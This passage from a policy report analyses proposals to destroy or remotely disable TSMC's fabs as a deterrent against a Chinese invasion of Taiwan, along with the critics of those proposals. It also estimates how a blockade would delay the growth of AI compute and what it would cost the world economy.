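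Mendis and Yau object that deterrence normally threatens the enemy's assets, while this plan threatens Taiwan's own. They add that Taiwan's forces would need advanced chips to make missiles during the war. McKinney and Harris accept that Taiwanese people would find the plan unappealing and that making it credible would be a "major challenge". They still think making the threat credible would be easier than convincing Beijing that the United States would risk a great-power war.

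### The critics and McKinney's replies

Data Center Dynamics reported that *Broken Nest* was the War College's most downloaded paper of 2021. China's Taiwan Affairs Office published a full-page rebuttal that December. By early 2023 Chinese state media were writing about an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the phrase.

In a 2024 essay, McKinney calls the campaign disinformation. He writes that it almost always left out the condition that China had invaded, and that the plan had been for Taiwan to act with American support. The correction is fair, though the original article did recommend that both governments plan the destruction. Chinese propagandists could also quote real Americans such as O'Brien, who had said that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands.

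Taiwanese officials rejected the idea too. In October 2022 the island's security chief said there was no need to blow up TSMC, because China could not use the fabs without parts from ASML. In May 2023 the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States "blow up TSMC". McKinney replies that such assurances were almost "invitations to take TSMC", since they led Beijing to expect the factories to be left standing. But the warning that China could not use the fabs should also deter an invasion, unless Beijing thinks its engineers could get them working without ASML.

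Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, objected at a Milken Institute event in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and that Flournoy's position implies buying advanced chips from China just after it had conquered Taiwan. He is right that much of the $2 trillion would be lost even if nobody destroyed the fabs deliberately. His reply is weaker if the invasion is short or fails, because intact fabs could then resume production much sooner than ruined ones.

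David Sacks made the broadest case against the threat in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, which McKinney dates to May 2023. He doubts that losing the fabs would deter Chinese leaders who put unification above the economy. Hioe (2023) objected similarly in *New Bloom* after US congressman Seth Moulton spoke about such a threat. McKinney again replies that losing the chips would still count against invading.

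Sacks calls the threat counterproductive because it supports Beijing's message that Washington sees Taiwan as a pawn, and because people may be less willing to fight for a country their ally plans to wreck. McKinney blames Chinese disinformation for the backlash. That may explain much of the anger, but the anger could still weaken the public's will to resist, which the strategy relies on.

Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson wrote in a 2024 study for the Baker Institute in Houston that destroying the fabs would make the worst outcome even harder to reverse. McKinney replies that this "is exactly the point", because a loss that China could later reverse would deter it less. He is right about deterrence, but a permanent loss also gives Taiwan more reason to hesitate to destroy the fabs if China invades.

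Chan's main objection is that a war over Taiwan would damage China's economy so much that losing some chip factories would add little. Cliff agrees, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year and would probably stop. Chan thinks the example's figure of 15 for the lost chips is far too high next to 90 for the war itself. Chan would rather threaten to destroy the invasion force and then the rest of China's military, which Cliff considers dangerously escalatory. Cliff still thinks any added harm to Beijing helps, provided that Taiwan and the United States do not rely on punishment alone.

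In *Deterrence Gap*, McKinney and Harris (2024) put the chance of a major invasion within ten years near the top of the 51 to 80 percent range, with moderate confidence. One reason they give is that China is being cut off from the global chip supply chain, so it has less to lose. In a survey they cite, only 10 percent of specialists considered an invasion likely. McKinney and Harris now recommend combining several deterrents, with Taiwan in the leading role.

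### Colby's American version

Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's head of policy, wrote in May 2023 that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched" and that this was "not just a Taiwanese decision", Data Center Dynamics reported. In 2024 he called disabling or destroying TSMC "table stakes" if China was taking over the island. He also argued that Taiwan would make an invasion more likely by refusing to threaten its own fabs, because Beijing would see the refusal as a sign of weak resolve, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict*.

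An American threat to destroy the fabs is in one way more credible than a Taiwanese one, because if deterrence failed, the United States would still have a reason to keep them from a rival and would not be destroying its own factories. But an American threat does more political harm in Taiwan. Hioe (2025) wrote that Colby's remarks caused alarm and anger there and gave material to people who argue that the United States is an unreliable ally. In January 2025 a Chinese spokesperson cited the remarks as a warning that relying on the United States would bring Taiwan harm, according to Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'*.

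Colby's main strategy is deterrence by denial. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee for his March 2025 confirmation hearing, he stressed the role of American forces stationed abroad in "a denial defense along the first island chain", the line of islands that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. He told senators that Taiwan was very important but "not an existential interest" (US Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-298*). The Taipei Times (2025) reported that he also said Taiwan's fall would be a disaster for American interests and pressed Taiwan to spend closer to 10 percent of GDP on defence.

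The Senate confirmed Colby in April 2025 by 54 votes to 45. In March 2026 he returned to the committee to defend the Pentagon's new National Defense Strategy, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Strong and clear, but quiet’* (2026). The chairman, Roger Wicker, criticised the strategy for not mentioning Taiwan, according to Roque's *Pentagon policy head faces Senate questions over NDS*. Colby wrote his posts about TSMC while he was outside government, so they are evidence of his thinking and not of American war plans.

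### Could China run captured fabs?

Sacks thinks the United States could make the fabs useless to China without force, by barring American companies from supporting them. Three of those companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make machines that lay down microscopically thin layers of material or find nanometre-scale defects. Without such suppliers, Sacks argues, China could not maintain the existing equipment, let alone keep up with competitors. The network of foreign suppliers that Pham and Scholten describe supports his argument. China would also need TSMC's engineers, many of whom might flee or refuse to cooperate.

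McKinney doubts this would hold for long. He expects Chinese engineers to reach a "good enough" solution eventually, as they did with deep ultraviolet lithography, the generation before EUV. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese firms had bought those older machines from ASML and could get them serviced. After an invasion, they would have to keep far more complex machines running without the manufacturer's help.

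China would therefore probably be unable to produce leading-edge chips in captured fabs for the first few years. Its prospects over a decade or more are less certain. Even idle EUV machines could be useful to engineers trying to build their own, and fabs that make older chips would be easier to restart. A Chinese leader planning for the long term might still consider the fabs worth capturing, though much less valuable than a working TSMC.

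### Switching off the machines remotely

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable its EUV machines in Taiwan remotely. According to McKinney, the Dutch government had rehearsed a remote shutdown, and Taiwan's technology minister implied soon afterwards that it could be done over the internet. McKinney sees this as a cleaner version of his own idea, with less danger of an accident. He also thinks the threat is more credible because ASML and the Dutch government are involved.

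Part of the reason may be that the Netherlands would not be destroying its own economy. A shutdown would also leave the buildings and most of the equipment intact. If ASML could reverse it, Taiwan might resume production after a failed invasion, which makes the threat less painful to carry out than demolition. But if the machines can be restored, Beijing may hope that its own engineers could eventually do it.

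McKinney warns that a remote shutdown of the EUV machines would depend on communications that China might cut before an invasion, and he wants Taiwan to have more robust satellite internet. Fabs that make older chips do not use EUV machines, so the shutdown would not stop China from trying to restart those fabs.

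## What would a blockade of Taiwan do to AI?

A full blockade would stop most new AI chips from reaching data centres, but the chips already installed would keep running. A year-long blockade would set back the growth of AI compute (the total processing power available for training and running AI models) by roughly ten months. American AI companies would lose more new computing power than Chinese ones, but China's economy would shrink more than America's.

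### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

China could interrupt the supply of chips without damaging a fab. How quickly the supply recovered would depend on whether the fabs survived and whether they could still get fuel and materials.

| | Fabs | Energy and other imports | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Undamaged, and able to run while supplies arrive | China inspects cargoes and can delay or turn back the ones it chooses | Slower, or stopped when China chooses |
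| Blockade | Undamaged, but likely to stop as supplies run out | Mostly cut off | Mostly cut off |
| Invasion | Likely to stop because of strikes, power cuts or fleeing engineers | Cut off | Cut off, possibly for years |

Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy. Natural gas generates about half of its electricity, and the island usually stores no more than about two weeks' supply. Fabs run day and night, and even a brief power cut can ruin wafers that have spent weeks in production. The government could give fabs priority for electricity, but the fabs would still need imported chemicals and spare parts.

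A quarantine could gradually become a blockade. In February, Bloomberg Economics published scenarios for the Taiwan Strait, which Insurance Journal (2026) reprinted. In one, China starts with customs inspections while navy ships wait nearby, and aircraft have to disclose their cargo or land in China for inspection. Bloomberg's analysts consider a total blockade unlikely, because it could start a war and would not guarantee China control of Taiwan.

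In *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* (Chandran, 2026), the news site Rest of World interviewed Eyck Freymann, a Hoover fellow at Stanford University who wrote *Defending Taiwan*. Freymann called the silicon shield real but "overrated". It is real because Washington and Beijing both want TSMC to keep working, which discourages the most catastrophic kinds of war. But China's coast guard could choke the island's economy without touching a fab by inspecting every ship leaving the port of Kaohsiung. China would then decide whether the chips TSMC kept making could leave the island.

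To cut off chip exports, China would need to control flights as well as ships, as in Bloomberg's scenario. Finished chips are small and valuable, and most of them leave Taiwan by air. Controlling flights would mean being ready to use force against civilian aircraft that refuse to comply. Inspecting ships alone would hurt chipmaking more slowly, by holding up fuel and materials.

Freymann also doubts that American export controls could keep TSMC's chips from China in a crisis. Traders routinely move chips through third countries such as Malaysia, and the controls would need lasting support from European and Japanese companies that depend on sales to China.

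A quarantine could also fail quickly. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan* includes a scenario in which Chinese forces try to quarantine the main ports after deadly clashes, but American warships escort merchant ships through without incident, and the conflict lasts several weeks. The scenario is a premise for estimating costs, not a forecast. An interruption that short would delay AI chips without destroying the capacity to make them.

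### From design to data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many AI companies use to train and run their models, depend on Taiwan at several steps. Nvidia designs them in the United States, and TSMC makes the processors on wafers, mostly in Taiwan and partly in Arizona. Memory makers, led by South Korea's SK Hynix, produce high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the processors.

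TSMC's packaging plants then join the parts using a technique called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS. A top-end Blackwell unit has two large processor dies and eight stacks of memory, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. Taiwanese firms also dominate the next step, building the finished units into servers, though they have factories in Mexico and the United States as well. After that, data centres need only spare parts from Taiwan to run the servers.

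*Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that packaging has at times limited Nvidia's AI chip shipments more than wafer supply has. In late 2025, all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines were in Taiwan. Wafers from its American fab were crossing the Pacific for this last stage of production, according to I-Connect007 and TrendForce (2025).

A blockade would therefore also hold up chips that TSMC makes in the United States. The company could store the wafers and package them later, but data centres could not use the chips until then. Some less powerful products, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, do not need CoWoS.

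### What Arizona can replace, and when

Only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs is making chips. It has produced 4-nanometre-class chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. That process is advanced enough for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but their successor, Rubin, is designed for a 3-nanometre process that Arizona does not yet offer. AI companies also share the fab with Apple, which says it is getting more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

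Builders finished the structure of the second fab in 2025, but TSMC said on its October earnings call that it does not expect to make 3-nanometre chips there in volume until the third quarter of 2027 (Zhang, *台积电法说会*, in Chinese). Before then, TSMC has to install the machines and get them to produce usable chips consistently, and customers have to qualify their designs on the new line. The third fab should make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date.

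TSMC also wants to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, may start sooner at the Arizona plant it is building, which I-Connect007 expected to open in 2027 or 2028. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S.* (2026), and Nvidia has promised Amkor a $1.5 billion prepayment. Amkor plans to finish a second phase of the plant, nearly twice the size of the first, by the end of 2029.

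On these schedules, American plants could make and package some advanced AI chips from about 2028, but far too few to replace Taiwan's. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick judged in 2025 that the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and TSMC's later announcements are consistent with that. A blockade could delay the American plants further by cutting them off from Taiwanese engineers and suppliers.

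Taiwan's own capacity is also growing. Zhang reports that TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. One of the foreign plants, in Japan, should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028.

Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors outside Taiwan. But engineers would have to rework a chip designed for TSMC's process before another company could make it, which can take a year or more. Bloomberg's economists also expect that a war would disrupt chipmaking in other countries by cutting off Taiwanese materials and packaging.

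### Installed chips and new chips

If Taiwan stopped supplying chips, companies would have only the chips they already have, Eric Breckenfeld of the American chip industry's lobby group said in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*. Google would stop building new servers, but its existing ones would keep working.

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and would normally have 200 a year later. If 90 percent of the new chips stop arriving, companies can add only 10 units instead of 100, and the total reaches 110. That is 45 percent less than it would have been, but still more than at the start. If 3 of the original units also failed and their owners could not replace them, the total would be 107.

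TSMC's expansion plans suggest a more realistic growth rate. It aims to increase its CoWoS packaging capacity by more than 80 percent a year between 2022 and 2027, according to Zhao in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*, another Chinese report. If the yearly output of AI chips kept growing at that rate and companies kept their old chips running, the total number in use would eventually grow at the same rate. This target probably understates the growth of AI computing power, because each new generation of chips is more powerful than the last.

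Estimates of Taiwan's share also differ. Freymann told Chandran that TSMC makes 99 percent of the chips used to train the most advanced AI models. Bloomberg's economists calculate that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's cutting-edge processors. Their figure covers all such processors, including those Samsung makes for phones, so it probably understates Taiwan's share of AI chips.

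| Normal growth in a year | Share of new chips lost | Total after a normal year | Total after a year's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 200 | 110 |
| 80% | 62% | 180 | 130 |
| 80% | 90% | 180 | 108 |
| 80% | 99% | 180 | 101 |

With 80 percent growth and a 90 percent loss, the world would end the year with 108 units, a level it would normally reach in about seven weeks. If growth then resumed at its old rate, AI compute would be a little over ten months behind schedule. The delay would be longer if the fabs had stood idle, because Insurance Journal reports that they could need months to restart exports. It would be shorter if the fabs kept working during a quarantine, since TSMC could stockpile chips and ship them afterward.

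### The pace of AI development

A ten-month delay in computing power might delay AI by less than ten months, because researchers could improve their algorithms and companies could move chips from serving customers to training new models. But customers would compete for the same chips, so the price of computing would rise. Projects that needed far more chips than any company already had would probably suffer most.

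American export controls have already left China's AI companies short of chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek delayed a model for lack of computing power, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, and the head of Huawei's cloud business acknowledged in 2024 that China's computing power was limited. Yet in August 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick put China's best models only a few months behind America's. This suggests that a shortage slows AI development without stopping it. A blockade might slow it more than the export controls have, because under the controls Chinese companies could still obtain some foreign chips and learn from more advanced American models. In a blockade, the leading American companies would have no more advanced models to learn from.

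A financial crisis could add to the slowdown. Bloomberg's economists warn that American share prices and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI, and that a Taiwan crisis could cause a bigger crash than their model predicts. AI companies that rely on investors' money might then struggle to pay for the chips they could still get.

### The cost to the world economy

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a one-year blockade would cut world output by 5.3 percent. Its worst case, a war between the United States and China, would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. It gave no dollar figure for the blockade, but scaling from the war estimate gives about $5.9 trillion. Two years earlier, it had estimated $5 trillion for a blockade and $10 trillion for a war, according to *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024), a note from the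 Japanese bank MUFG.

The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, has a much lower estimate for a blockade. On its website Vision of Humanity, it puts the loss at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 percent of world output.

| Estimate | Blockade, first year | War, first year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, January 2024 | $5 trillion (5%) | $10 trillion (10%) | Several economic models |
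| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | 5.3% (about $5.9 trillion in proportion to the war) | $10.6 trillion (9.6%) | Models of chip shortages, trade barriers and financial shocks |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, after 2024 | $2.7 trillion (2.8%) | $10 trillion | Not stated |

Bloomberg's blockade figure depends on severe assumptions. Its economists assume that manufacturers cannot work around missing chips, so production falls as much as chip supply does, by 60 percent for smartphones and other advanced electronics and by 30 percent for cars and home electronics. They also assume that the United States and China put 50 percent tariffs on each other's goods. Stockpiles would soften the shock, and the economists expect a real blockade to last much less than the full year they modelled.

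The institute's article does not explain its method, so the reason for its lower total is unclear. Despite the lower total, the institute expects a blockade to shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40 percent, compared with 12.5 percent in Bloomberg's estimate.

Both organisations expect China to suffer badly. The institute expects Chinese output to fall by about 7 percent. Bloomberg expects it to fall by 8.9 percent, against 3.2 percent for the United States. China's losses could be higher, because Bloomberg includes disruption to shipping only in its war scenario. Goods worth $2.45 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade, passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, much of it on the way to or from Chinese ports. If shipping companies avoided the Strait during a blockade, China would lose some of that trade.

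### Does AI make Taiwan a target?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that China might attack Taiwan to erase America's lead in AI, and they think rapid progress in AI would increase the danger. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might try to cut off its supply of chips. They would have the most reason to do so before the Arizona plants could replace Taiwan's chips. Xi Jinping has also ordered China's military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, so its preparations could coincide with the period when America is most exposed.

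Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict that China will attack for this reason. They expect politics to matter more than AI in any Chinese decision. They also doubt that China's military is ready, and think Beijing may believe that American companies are exaggerating how close they are to human-level AI.

A blockade would reduce America's lead in computing power, but slowly. Suppose the United States starts with 74 units of computing power and China with 15, in line with the shares Pham and Scholten report. Suppose also that both would normally grow 80 percent a year, and that a blockade cut off 90 percent of America's new chips and none of China's. A year later, America would have about 80 units and China 27. America would have gone from about five times China's computing power to three times, and China would need roughly three years to catch up.

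Even this example overstates how well China would do, since it would probably lose the Nvidia chips that Washington now lets some Chinese companies buy. Three years is also far longer than Bloomberg's analysts expect a blockade to last, and by then more of the Arizona plants should be working. An invasion that wrecked the fabs would slow American AI for longer, but Bloomberg's economists estimate that a war with the United States would cut China's economic output by 11 percent in the first year.

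China has less reason to hurry than the argument suggests. TSMC plans to build more than twice as many new plants in Taiwan as in other countries, so the United States will probably still depend heavily on the island after 2027.

The danger is greater if Chinese leaders believe that AI will soon give one country a decisive military advantage. They might then accept a deep recession in exchange for a ten-month delay. But for the same reason, the United States would have a stronger motive to break the blockade and keep the chips coming.
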